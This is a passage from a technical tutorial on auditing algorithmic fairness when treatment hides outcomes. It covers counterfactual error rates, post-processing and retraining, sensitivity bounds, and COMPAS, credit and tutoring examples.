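The tool now satisfies counterfactual equalized odds. It flags 14 fewer majority students in need and no new minority students. If the school tutors exactly the flagged students, it still reaches 59 per cent of the minority students in need, just under the 60 per cent whom teachers reached before the tool existed.

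The program can do little for the minority because it uses only each student's group and flag. To raise the minority's cTPR to 0.66, it would have to flag 17 per cent of the unflagged minority students at random. This would add 120 flags per 1,000 students, of which only 28 would go to students in need.

A school that controls its own tool should therefore first try retraining it to predict untreated risk. A tool that identifies students like Ruth can find more students in need without removing flags from others. Post-processing makes more sense for a bought-in tool that the school cannot alter. Once the analyst has worked out k and m, applying them requires only the tool's flag and the student's group.

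A looser limit removes fewer of the majority's flags. If each error rate could differ by up to five percentage points between groups, the program would keep 97 per cent of the majority's flags, add none, and flag 128 of the 200 students in need.

The result also depends on how the district weighs the two kinds of error. If it counted a false positive as more than about twice as bad as a false negative, the optimal way to reach exact parity in this example would be to flag nobody. If it counted a false negative as more than about six times as bad as a false positive, the optimal solution would be to flag everyone. Both solutions equalize the error rates but are useless for choosing whom to tutor.

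### Results in simulations and real data

Mishler and colleagues tested the method in 2020 with samples of 100 to 20,000 simulated people, running each size 500 times. The corrected tool approached the best possible one at the square-root rate with the doubly robust formula, and more slowly with the outcome model alone. They imitated modelling errors by adding noise to the true values of μ0 and π, so the test confirms the theory but does not show how well real models would perform.

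In another simulation they started from the best possible predictor of Y0, which was wrong for 24 per cent of people and had gaps of 23 percentage points in the cFPR and 40 in the cFNR. Removing both gaps raised the share of wrong predictions to 34 per cent. They did not consider this a substantial loss, but it means ten more wrong predictions per hundred people.

They also applied the program to COMPAS scores for 5,278 defendants in Broward County from 2013 to 2016. They counted defendants as detained if they stayed in jail for more than three days after arrest, and allowed gaps of up to five points.

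| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| cFPR, Black defendants | 43% | 39% |
| cFPR, white defendants | 24% | 42% |
| cFNR, Black defendants | 30% | 36% |
| cFNR, white defendants | 53% | 41% |
| All errors | 36% | 39% |

The gaps fell from 19 and 23 points to 3 and 5. (These figures are calculated from the group rates because the paper's own list of gaps seems to have swapped the two kinds of error.) The program removed 9 per cent of the Black defendants' high-risk labels and gave high-risk labels to 23 per cent of the white defendants who had been low-risk. Most of the narrowing in false positives therefore came from wrongly labelling more white defendants. Among Black defendants who would not have reoffended, the share labelled high-risk fell by only four points. If judges detained people based on the label, the correction would increase the total number of people jailed who would not have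 reoffended.

Mishler and colleagues presented this as an illustration, because they had few characteristics to adjust for and the three-day rule was somewhat arbitrary. Requiring no gap would have changed almost a fifth of the labels and raised the error rate to about 40 per cent.

The Allegheny County hotline data had no existing tool to correct, so the researchers trained one on screened-out calls and flagged the riskiest quarter. The gaps between groups were already small, at about 2 percentage points in the cFPR and 9 in the cFNR. With gaps limited to one point, the program flagged almost nobody when false positives were weighted more than 1.5 times as heavily as false negatives, and everyone when false negatives were weighted more than twice as heavily as false positives. In between, it left the tool nearly unchanged. The researchers concluded that with no existing tool to preserve,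 it would be better to build the fairness requirement into training.

### Building the requirement into training

Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *FADE*, did this by combining several predictors into one. The combination can include an existing tool, newly trained models, or both, and the method chooses their weights to minimise

average of (prediction − Y0)² + λ1 × (false positive gap)² + λ2 × (false negative gap)²

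with φ again standing in for Y0. Larger values of λ1 and λ2 put more pressure on the gaps. The best weights have an exact formula, so an analyst can compare many settings quickly. Mishler and Kennedy trained and evaluated 1,331 combinations in under ten seconds on a 2013 laptop. The result is an ordinary score, and two people with the same record get the same one, which random flips cannot promise.

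In the simulation, the best combination without penalties had gaps of 0.10 and 0.08 between the groups' average scores. One of the penalised combinations reduced these to 0.01 and 0.02 and had the same accuracy to two decimal places. Unlike the linear program, this method can use everything in the record, so it does not have to equalise the groups by making one group's predictions worse.

Their COMPAS results, from 2021, support retraining first:

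| Predictor | Squared error | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Logistic regression | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Best combination without penalties | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The logistic regression, which used only age and number of prior arrests and had no fairness penalty, beat COMPAS on all three measures. Nearly all of the 1,331 combinations also improved on COMPAS, and some closed a gap completely with little loss of accuracy, but the simple regression already achieved much of the improvement.

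These gaps are differences in average scores. Two groups with equal averages can still have unequal error rates once someone applies a cut-off, so an analyst has to check the resulting flags as well. Choosing the best of 1,331 combinations on one test set also favours combinations that did well by chance. In a separate study of income data, Mishler and Kennedy checked their chosen models on fresh records and found differences of at most about 0.005. That check used nearly 10,000 records, whereas each of the five parts of the COMPAS data had only about 1,040.

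### Several groups at once

The same formulas work when A stands for a combination of characteristics, such as age and race. Wastvedt and colleagues report the average and largest differences between groups, as well as the variance of the differences. In an invented example, they raised the false negative rate of only the smallest combined group. A measure calculated for each characteristic separately hardly changed.

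Comparing more groups creates a statistical problem. The summaries add up absolute differences, which are never negative, so random noise makes a fair tool look unfair. In their simulations, every estimation method overstated the unfairness of a nearly fair tool when samples were small. The usual bootstrap, which resamples the data to measure uncertainty, also fails when the true difference is close to zero. They replaced it with a version that draws smaller samples and rescales the results.

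They also proposed a "u-value". The analyst chooses a limit for tolerable unfairness, then shuffles the group labels many times. The u-value is the share of shuffles in which unfairness in the real data exceeds unfairness in the shuffled data by more than the limit. A low value is evidence that the tool is within the limit. This method requires evidence that a tool is fair, whereas an ordinary significance test can make a tool seem fair merely because the sample is small. With a limit of ten points, the COVID-19 tool they examined had high u-values for both the average and the maximum difference.

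Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, proposed borrowing information from other groups and from outside data when a group is too small to analyse separately. The outside data need only include people's characteristics and group membership, not outcomes or predictions, so more sources can be used.

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) introduces the "unfairness tree", which looks for groups that were not specified in advance. It computes φ for each patient and repeatedly splits the patients where a tool's performance differs most. In simulations with 1,000 people, it raised a false alarm 4.8 per cent of the time and detected large calibration errors 94 per cent of the time, but it often missed small ones.

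The paper applies the method to 30,510 heart attack patients from an early 1990s trial that randomly assigned clot-dissolving drugs, which makes ignorability plausible. Y0 was death within 30 days on the older drug. Six risk models performed about equally well overall, but one underestimated risk for a group of 5,013 patients treated outside the United States and overestimated it for a group of 5,993 treated in the United States. The method can also search for differences in the cTPR, but the simulations tested only calibration. An analyst should confirm any group it finds on new data, because the search picks out the largest differences, including those due to chance.

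Software is now available, but its users need to check which counterfactual it computes. *FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) translates the estimators for combined groups from R into Python. Its formulas define errors by the outcome without treatment, but its text describes the same component as randomly assigning people to different groups. Another component does change group membership. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases* (2026) applies the toolkit to American health records and reports error rates under randomised group membership, with intervals that overlap widely between groups. Those rates do not show whether past treatment hid one group's need, and the overlapping intervals do not establish that the groups' rates are equal.

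### Signs of failure

Some problems are visible in the output before anyone uses the estimates:

| Sign | Why it matters | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A few untreated people have very large weights | They dominate the estimate | Check who they are; restrict the analysis to people who might go untreated |
| The weighted untreated people still differ from everyone else in X | The treatment model is wrong | Try another model |
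| A group has few untreated people with some combination of S and Y | One more or one fewer case changes its error rate | Merge groups, borrow information or report no estimate |
| An estimated error rate is below 0 or above 1 | The corrections are too unstable | Use an estimator that stays within the limits |
| The interval for a gap is wider than the gap the user would accept | The data cannot show whether the tool meets the target | Collect more data |
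| The program flags almost everyone or almost nobody | The error rates are equal because the tool no longer distinguishes people | Reconsider the costs or retrain |

Weights grow quickly as the probability of treatment approaches 1. A pupil who had a 0.98 chance of getting a tutor but did not get one has a weight of 50. If her untreated risk is 0.6 and she fails, her φ is 20.6, so she alone adds more than 20 to the estimated number in need. A standard check is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Ten people, nine with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 50, have an effective sample size of about 1.4 equally weighted people.

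Analysts often cap π or drop extreme cases. Mishler and colleagues removed the roughly 20 per cent of hotline calls whose chance of investigation was above 0.99, and their results hardly changed when they put the calls back. Wastvedt and colleagues dropped 19 patients with a chance of transfer above 0.7. They also chose a simple regression over a random forest for the treatment model, partly because the regression's weights made the untreated patients more similar to the full patient group. Capping π keeps the weights small but adds no information about people who were almost always treated.

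The weighted estimator can fail for small groups even when the weights are moderate, as with the younger Black patients in the COVID-19 study, because it needs at least one untreated person in each group for every combination of flag and outcome.

When intervals are wide, a correction can also fail without the estimates showing it. After the COMPAS adjustment, both estimated gaps were within the five-point limit, but the 95 per cent interval for one ran from 12 points in one direction to 2 in the other, so the true gap could have been more than twice the limit.

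## Measuring how far a fairness finding depends on the assumptions

A confidence interval around a corrected error rate accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that ignorability is false. An analyst who cannot test ignorability can drop it and calculate every error rate consistent with the records. Alternatively, the analyst can use sensitivity analysis, which involves assuming that ignorability fails by a stated amount and calculating how large the failure would have to be to change the conclusion.

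### Worst-case bounds on untreated risk

A group's untreated risk combines its untreated and treated members:

P(Y0 = 1 | A = a) = P(Y = 1, D = 0 | A = a) + P(D = 1 | A = a) × P(Y0 = 1 | D = 1, A = a)

The records give the first term and the treatment rate. They don't give the last factor, the share of treated people who would have had the bad outcome without treatment, so it could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lowest possible risk, P(Y = 1, D = 0 | A = a). Setting it to 1 gives the highest, which adds P(D = 1 | A = a), so the width of the interval is the group's treatment rate.

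Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, trace such bounds to work that the economist Charles Manski began publishing in 1989.

In the simulation by Coston and colleagues, 71 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other received treatment, so the ranges of possible risk without treatment are 0.71 and 0.40 wide. If 30 per cent of the untreated people in each group had the bad outcome, the more-treated group's risk without treatment could be anywhere from 9 to 80 per cent, and the less-treated group's from 18 to 58 per cent. The records are less informative about the more-treated group, where successful treatment can also hide more need.

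Neither a larger sample nor more recorded characteristics would narrow these intervals, because their average width over all kinds of people is still the treatment rate. Intervals with widths of 0.71 and 0.40 must overlap, since both lie between 0 and 1 and their widths add up to more than 1. Worst-case bounds therefore cannot show that these two groups differ in need, whatever the data.

### Limiting the hidden confounding

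The ends of the intervals are usually hard to believe. At 80 per cent, every treated person in the more-treated group would have had the bad outcome, compared with 30 per cent of the untreated. Rambachan and colleagues let the analyst limit this difference with a number Γ. A simple version for tutoring, where teachers tend to pick pupils they worry about, is that treated people are at least as risky as similar untreated people, but at most Γ times as risky:

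P(Y0 = 1 | D = 0, A, X) ≤ P(Y0 = 1 | D = 1, A, X) ≤ Γ × P(Y0 = 1 | D = 0, A, X)

In that paper, people whose outcome is on record have D = 1, whereas here they have D = 0. Ignorability is the case Γ = 1. If m is the risk among a group's untreated members and the limit applies to the group as a whole, the group's highest possible untreated risk is m × [1 + P(D = 1 | A = a) × (Γ − 1)], as long as no risk exceeds 1.

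| Limit | More-treated group | Less-treated group |
|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 (ignorability) | 30% | 30% |
| Γ = 1.25 | 30% to 35% | 30% to 33% |
| Γ = 1.5 | 30% to 41% | 30% to 36% |
| None | 9% to 80% | 18% to 58% |

Under ignorability, the two groups have equal need. If the treated people in both groups were 1.5 times as risky as the untreated, need would be 41 per cent in the group with more treatment and 36 per cent in the other. Hidden confounding of the same strength in both groups creates this 5-point gap because it applies to more people in the group with more treatment. If only that group had hidden confounding, the gap would be 11 points.

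A conclusion's breakdown value is the value of Γ at which it fails. If a gap of up to five points is tolerable, the finding of equal need has a breakdown value of about 1.54 when the confounding is the same in both groups, and about 1.23 when it affects only the more-treated group. Neither value is extreme, since the ratio was 1.86 in the earlier example of pupils with trouble at home, where 52 per cent of the tutored and 28 per cent of the untutored would have failed without a tutor.

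### From need to error rates

Error rates require more care because the unknown outcomes enter both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose each of the same two groups has 1,000 people, and the tool flags 400 in each. Treatment is equally common among flagged and unflagged people. Among the untreated, 60 per cent of flagged people and 10 per cent of unflagged people had the bad outcome. Under ignorability, 240 flagged and 60 unflagged people in each group are in need, so the cTPR is 240/300, or 80 per cent, in both.

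| Limit | More-treated group, cTPR | Less-treated group, cTPR |
|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 (ignorability) | 80% | 80% |
| Γ = 1.5 | 75% to 84% | 77% to 83% |
| None | 14% to 95% | 34% to 89% |

The lower ends correspond to a school that routinely tutors flagged pupils but picks unflagged pupils for reasons missing from the records. Its tutored unflagged pupils are at higher risk than their records suggest, so the tool has missed more pupils in need than the analyst thinks. With Γ up to 1.5, the more-treated group's cTPR could be anywhere from 8.1 points below the other group's to 7.5 points above it. A gap of five points is possible once Γ reaches about 1.3.

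If instead every treated person had exactly 1.5 times the risk, the cTPR would stay at 80 per cent in both groups, but the groups' levels of need would differ by five percentage points. The same hidden confounding can therefore overturn a finding about need without changing one about error rates.

### Audits with hidden confounding

Data from before a treatment existed can replace part of the assumption. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, studied P(D = 1 | Y0 = 1, A), the opportunity rate from the tutoring example. Suppose earlier records show that 90 of 100 patients would die untreated, and doctors now treat 50. At most ten of those 50 would have survived without treatment, so doctors treated between 40 and 50 of the 90 who needed it. The opportunity rate is therefore between 44 and 56 per cent, however the doctors chose whom to treat.

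Recorded characteristics help narrow the range of possible rates. Suppose 30 of 100 patients would die without treatment, and doctors treat 30 patients. The treatment rate among the patients who would die could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. But if both groups fall entirely among the 50 oldest patients, at least ten patients must be in both, which raises the lower bound to a third. The method assumes that untreated risk has not changed since the earlier period for people with the same characteristics.

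Byun and colleagues applied this to Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, using a national database of US patient records. The bounds without a limit on confounding were useless because few patients died and treatment was more common than death. They therefore introduced a limit γ on the chance of treatment:

1/γ ≤ P(D = 1 | Y0 = 0, X) / P(D = 1 | Y0 = 1, X) ≤ γ

Among patients who would have died untreated, Black patients were treated at a lower rate than white patients for every γ up to 1.11, and than Asian patients for every γ up to 1.21.

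To judge those numbers, the researchers left diabetes, a factor they could measure, out of the characteristics and calculated how strongly it was related to treatment on the same scale, which gave 1.09. They concluded that only a hidden factor more influential than diabetes could explain the disparities. For Black and white patients, however, the threshold of 1.11 is only slightly higher than 1.09, and several weaker factors could together exceed it. The assumption that untreated risk stays stable is also demanding for COVID-19, because new variants emerge and immunity grows.

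Rambachan and colleagues examined a credit score using 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. About a third of the applications were funded, meaning the bank approved the loan and the applicant accepted it, and the bank could observe defaults only for these. Among funded applicants, the score's mean squared error was 0.169 for those below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones.

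AUROC gave a different result on the same data. It was 0.616 below the median income and 0.603 above it, and the two ranges already overlapped almost entirely at Γ = 1.25. A breakdown value therefore applies only to one measure of one disparity, not to the tool as a whole. The paper presents the case as an illustration, which seems right because only 2 per cent of funded loans defaulted within five months. Predicting zero risk for every funded applicant would therefore have given a squared error of 0.02.

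### Conclusions that hold for any missing outcomes

Even when the bounds on one tool's performance are very wide, it can still be possible to tell which of two tools is better. Suppose a lender knows the outcomes of 600 of the 1,000 applicants in one group. Its current rule is wrong about 150 of the 600, and a proposed rule is wrong about 90. The rules disagree about 50 of the other 400 applicants. Even if the current rule is right about all 50, the proposed rule makes ten fewer errors overall. Yet the current rule's error rate could be anything from 15 to 55 per cent. If the rules disagreed about 70 of the 400, the lender could no longer be sure which was better.

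Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, turn this idea into a general test. They measure accuracy by each group's share of wrong classifications and unfairness by the gap in demographic parity. The test fills in every missing outcome with the current rule's prediction, which is the case most favourable to that rule. If another rule can still do better in that case, a single alternative makes both groups' predictions more accurate without widening the gap, whatever the missing outcomes are.

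This matters for US employment law, under which even a job-related selection procedure can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests. The test needs no assumption about why outcomes are missing, but every kind of person in the data must have some recorded outcomes of each type. It also needs a fairness measure that does not depend on outcomes. The result therefore does not cover counterfactual equalized odds, where missing outcomes would affect fairness as well as accuracy. The October 2026 draft is preliminary, and the software and applications are still in development.

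### Sensitivity of counterfactual fairness

For counterfactual fairness, the missing data are a person's features in another group, so limits on treatment do not help. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, instead varied the correlation between background factors. Their main example predicts law students' first-year grades from earlier grades and an admission test. The usual model gives each of these two features its own background factor and assumes that the factors are unrelated. A hidden cause such as family support could violate this by raising both. The method has four steps:

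1. Fit the model with unrelated factors and build a counterfactually fair predictor from them.
2. Fit the model again, with a correlation p between the factors.
3. Use the second model to work out each student's grades and test score had the student's race been different.
4. Run the predictor on this counterfactual record and average the squared change in its predictions.

The average is zero if the predictor is still fair. An analyst can also start from an unacceptable level of unfairness and find the smallest correlation that produces it. With more than two features, the worst case may not have every correlation at its limit, so the method searches over combinations of correlations.

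In the law school data, unfairness jumped at small correlations, changed slowly over a wide middle range and rose again near the extremes. The researchers suspected that small errors in the model caused the jump and numerical instability caused the final rise. A survey of British health service staff gave a similar pattern. In both cases the fair predictor scored lower on unfairness than two ordinary predictors, but their unfairness was measured differently, as the distance from the fair predictor's output rather than the change when a person's race changed.

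The 2019 method also keeps the causal graph and assumes that background factors simply add to each feature. It therefore excludes models like the earlier one, in which the best pupils in one group would have been the worst in the other.

### The COMPAS intervals

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (October 2025) does not restrict the equations in this way. Given a causal graph, its algorithm samples many structural models that fit the data and reports the interval that contains 95 per cent of the resulting values. This Bayesian interval depends on how the algorithm weights the models, so it can be narrower than worst-case bounds.

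The study applied the method to ProPublica's COMPAS data, reducing each variable to two values. It coded race as African-American or not, age as over or under 30, and scores as high if they were above 5 out of 10. It then divided the difference in high scores between groups into three parts: a direct effect of the attribute on the score, an indirect effect through the charge or criminal record, and a spurious effect from common causes of the attribute and the score.

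For race, the direct and indirect effects were exactly zero, and the study concluded that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race. The effects were zero because the causal graph, produced by a search algorithm and the researchers' judgement, has no path from race to the score. The paper's introductory diagram includes such a path, through criminal records, because a judge may treat the same conduct more strictly depending on race. An auditor who kept that path could not have concluded from the graph alone that COMPAS was fair.

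The spurious effect of race was between 23.5 and 27.7 percentage points. If race has no causal effect on the score, the spurious effect equals the observed difference in the rate of high scores, 25.4 points. The interval is narrow because the graph already fixes whether race has a causal effect on the score. The researchers still consider the spurious effect unfair, since an algorithm might use something like a defendant's postcode.

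For age, the graph leaves more open:

| Effect on the chance of a high score | 95% interval, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Direct effect of being over 30 instead of under 30 | −23.5 to 0.1 |
| Direct effect of the reverse change, for people over 30 | 3.3 to 45.1 |
| Spurious effect | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Total effect of being over 30, for people under 30 with more than two prior offences and a misdemeanour charge | 2.9 to 36.7 |
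| The same, with a felony charge | 1.2 to 25.4 |

The first two intervals suggest that being older directly lowers the score, though the first just includes zero. The last two suggest the opposite for young defendants with longer records. A claim about "the effect of age" therefore has to specify which change in age, which causal path and which people it refers to. The spurious effect could be large in either direction. The paper elsewhere gives the width of this interval as 42 points, but the endpoints here are 58 points apart. The results for sex were inconclusive.

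### How fragile the common measures are

Hidden confounding is rarely the only fault in a dataset. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) checked 14 datasets often used as fairness benchmarks. They looked for poor proxy labels, missing people or outcomes, and policies that change the outcome, as when a bank's interest rate affects whether a borrower repays. Every dataset had at least one of these faults, and about 60 per cent had all three.

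They then trained models to satisfy various fairness criteria and calculated how unfair each model could be if the data had faults of a given size. Demographic parity was the most robust criterion and predictive parity the most fragile. Equalized odds was more fragile than either error rate alone because their measure uses the larger of the two gaps in error rates. Demographic parity ignores labels, so wrong labels cannot affect it, but for the same reason it cannot show whether a tool misses people in need.

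Small faults in the data made some results meaningless. On the Adult census data, a model met equalized odds according to the recorded labels, but with up to 5 per cent of labels wrong and 5 per cent of the population missing, its true gap could have been as large as the measure allows. An error rate that is small overall can be large within a group. In the tutoring example with q = 0.8, minority pupils with a recorded failure make up only about 6 per cent of the district, so if 5 per cent of all labels were wrong, most of those pupils could be mislabelled.

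Assumptions can also make a result look more certain than it is. Fawkes and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis of COMPAS that allowed for unrecorded reoffending. When they removed one arrow from the causal graph, the range for the false negative rate became an exact value, although the data were the same. They advise starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time, to see which ones produce the conclusion.

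### Reporting an interval that includes parity and serious disparity

Before seeing the results, the analyst and the people who will use them should agree on how large a gap would be serious. An interval that includes both zero and a gap that large does not show whether the tool is fair. Describing it as "no evidence of disparity" is misleading. Quoting its midpoint as a best guess is also misleading, since nothing makes the middle of a worst-case interval more likely than its ends.

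A useful report gives the estimate under ignorability, the range under a plausible limit, the worst-case range and the breakdown value. It should also explain why the limit is plausible, for instance by leaving out an important recorded factor and measuring its influence, as Byun and colleagues did with diabetes. For the tool in the example above, it could read:

> If staff chose whom to treat using only the information in the records, the tool finds 80 per cent of people in need in both groups. If treated people were up to 1.5 times as likely as similar untreated people to have the bad outcome without treatment, the share it finds in the more-treated group could be anywhere from 8.1 percentage points lower to 7.5 points higher than in the other group. With no cap on that ratio, the range runs from 76 points lower to 61 points higher. A five-point gap becomes possible when the ratio reaches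 about 1.3. These data are not enough to determine whether the tool meets the five-point limit.

With real data, each end of a range also needs a confidence interval, because the analyst has estimated it from a sample.

The report should say what would narrow the range. Where withholding treatment is acceptable, staff could record whom they would treat and then use a lottery to leave 100 of those people untreated. They could use those people's outcomes to estimate the missing factor, P(Y0 = 1 | D = 1, A = a), to within about ten percentage points either way. For the group with a treatment rate of 71 per cent, this would narrow the range for untreated risk from 71 points to about 14.

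## Comparing decision rules by their effects on each group

Even if a school knew every pupil's Y0, it would not know whom a tutor would help, because some pupils who would fail without a tutor, like Paul, would also fail with one. A tool can therefore have equal error rates against Y0 in both groups and still send tutors to pupils who gain little from them. To learn whether people are better off, an analyst has to compare the outcomes that different decision rules would produce in each group.

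### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

Suppose a school has 100 pupils from poorer homes (group 0), 100 from richer homes (group 1) and 80 tutoring places. The expected benefit of a tutor is the fall in the risk of failing:

Δ(x, a) = P(Y0 = 1 | X = x, A = a) − P(Y1 = 1 | X = x, A = a)

Last year's results divide the pupils into three kinds:

| Last year's result | Pupils in each group | Risk without a tutor | Risk with a tutor, group 0 | Risk with a tutor, group 1 |
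|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed two subjects | 40 | 75% | 65% | 65% |
| Failed one subject | 40 | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Failed none | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A tutor does little for pupils who are far behind. Pupils who failed one subject gain more, but less so in group 0, whose members miss many sessions because the last bus leaves early. The school can give its 80 places to the pupils with the highest risk or to those with the highest expected benefit:

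| | No tutoring | Ranking by risk | Ranking by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, group 0 | 50 | 46 | 42 |
| Failures, group 1 | 50 | 46 | 34 |
| cTPR, both groups | | 60% | 40% |
| cFPR, both groups | | 20% | 40% |

Both rules satisfy counterfactual equalized odds exactly. Ranking by benefit prevents 24 failures instead of 8, and both groups do better under it, but it also creates a gap of eight failures between two groups that started with equal need. It looks useless when judged by error rates, because it picks pupils who would pass anyway as often as pupils who would fail.

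The choice becomes harder with only 40 places. A lottery among the pupils at highest risk would prevent about two failures in each group. Ranking by benefit would give every place to group 1 and prevent 16 failures there. Giving 20 places in each group to pupils who failed one subject would prevent four failures in group 0 and eight in group 1, and a later bus could double the number prevented in group 0.

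*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) compares the two rankings more generally. When the study simulated accurate estimates of treatment effects, ranking by those effects consistently produced better outcomes than ranking by risk, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people regardless of benefit. But real datasets can contain too little information to predict who will benefit most, which helps explain why agencies still rank by risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that there can be strong moral reasons to help high-risk people first, and that doing so often matches common ideas about who deserves help.

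### Loans that lower a group's credit scores

Equalising decisions can leave a group worse off than having no constraint at all. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a bank that chooses a credit-score cut-off for each group to maximise its profit. They assumed that repaying a loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For a borrower who repays with probability r, the expected change is

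75 × r − 150 × (1 − r)

which is positive only if r is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs r to be at least 80 per cent. Without a constraint, it therefore turns away some people who would gain from a loan, but it does not lend to people who can expect to lose from one.

Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group, so it lowers the cut-off for the group with lower scores and raises it for the other. At the most profitable share, expected losses on the last loans in one group balance expected profits on the last loans in the other, weighted by group size. Suppose group 0 is 18 per cent of the population and the last borrowers accepted in group 1 repay with probability 85 per cent. Counting a repaid loan as 1 and a default as −4, the bank expects to make 0.25 on each of those loans. It can therefore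 lose 0.25 × 82/18 = 1.14 on each of the last loans in group 0, whose borrowers repay with a probability of only 57 per cent. The expected change in those borrowers' scores is a fall of about 21 points.

The group's average score falls if such losses outweigh the gains of its safer borrowers. Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity will cause this under three conditions:

- Without a constraint, the bank would lend to a larger share of group 1 than of group 0.
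- Lending to group 0 at group 1's unconstrained rate would lower group 0's average score.
- Group 0 is a small enough part of the population.

Equal opportunity, which here means lending to the same share of people who would repay in each group, can also lead to too many loans or too few, so neither criterion is always safer than the other. If the bank already lends to a larger share of good borrowers in group 0 than in group 1, the constraint can make it lend less to group 0.

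The researchers then applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with black people as 18 per cent of the population and white people as 82 per cent. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the black group's average score. Equal opportunity raised it by about as much as unconstrained lending did. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the rules lowered it, because the bank lent so cautiously. The researchers calculated these changes rather than observing them in actual loans, and the model assumes that being refused a loan does not harm the applicant.

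The same paper gives an argument for constraints. If the bank underestimates how likely group 0 is to repay, it lends the group too little, so a rule that forces it to lend more is more likely to help.

Liu and colleagues also proposed an alternative, in which the bank raises the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. Later work has tried to build delayed effects into training. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) introduced an algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a classifier with unfair long-term effects below a limit the user sets. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, describes methods that estimate the delayed impact from later data and use it to choose the next decision rule. All of these methods need a measure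 of how decisions change people's lives, which error rates do not provide.

### Why another rule usually beats a causally fair one

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, extended the criticism to the causal criteria. Their example is a college that values each admission at

P(graduates if admitted | X) + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented group, otherwise 0)

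People may put different weights, λ ≥ 0, on diversity. One admissions rule dominates another if it uses no more places and everyone prefers it, whatever their λ.

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every possible population, every rule that exactly satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness or counterfactual fairness has an alternative that dominates it. Exceptions exist, but in a technical sense they are as rare as a randomly drawn number that equals exactly one half.

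For example, a rule that no other rule dominates can satisfy counterfactual equalized odds only by coincidence. Such a rule must admit the applicants most likely to graduate within each group, so it consists of one cut-off per group. With two groups, the college has two cut-offs to choose. Two requirements fix both cut-offs: the college must fill its places, and it must admit applicants who would graduate at the same rate in each group. Counterfactual equalized odds also requires equal admission rates among applicants who would not graduate, but the college has no cut-off left to adjust. The same argument applies to observational equalized odds.

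The theorem requires that each group contain someone worth admitting and that applicants' values vary smoothly, without clusters of people who have exactly the same value. The tutoring school violates the second condition because its pupils fall into three clusters. Ranking by benefit could therefore satisfy counterfactual equalized odds there while preventing as many failures as 80 places allow.

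The result can be more drastic for counterfactual fairness. Consider the kind of applicant with the highest chance of admission. The criterion requires her chance to equal the average chance of her counterfactual versions in the other group. Since none of them can have a higher chance than she does, they must all have the same chance. If changing her group could have given her any test score, this applies to every applicant in the other group. Those applicants are also the counterfactual versions of everyone else in her group, who must then have the same chance too, so the college has to admit by lottery.

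This conclusion depends on the causal model. In Nell's school, being a girl lowered any pupil's score by exactly ten points, so each record had only one counterfactual version and a tool could still rank pupils by U. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such a fixed shift unusual, since group membership probably affects some people's scores differently from others'.

Their simulation had 100,000 applicants. The underrepresented group had fewer educational opportunities, which lowered its members' preparation and test scores. The college saw only race and test score. With λ = 1/4, the researchers computed the best rule under each criterion. In every case, another rule admitted more applicants from the underrepresented group and produced more graduates. This was true even of counterfactual predictive parity, a weaker criterion that the general theorem does not cover. Counterfactual predictive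 parity requires that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted.

The alternative in the theorem could be only slightly better. The theorem also concerns exact equality, so a college that accepted a gap of a few percentage points might find a rule that satisfies its limit and that no other rule dominates.

### What defenders of constraints can answer

One answer is that the comparison leaves out people who value equal treatment for its own sake, since everyone in the theorem cares only about graduation and diversity. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, also criticise fairness definitions from the standpoint that only outcomes matter, but they acknowledge that uncertainty, subjectivity and the problem of adding up different people's outcomes can make it hard to act on. A college that believes applicants have a right to equal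 treatment could accept the theorem and keep its constraint, but it should then say that the constraint results in fewer graduates or less diversity.

A constraint can also express a judgement about whose welfare matters more. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) shows that maximising profit under a group constraint is equivalent to giving positive welfare weights to the disadvantaged group and negative weights to the advantaged one. This equivalence makes the constraint easier to understand, but the constraint may still not help. Hu and Chen (2019) proved in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that tightening a parity constraint can make both groups worse off.

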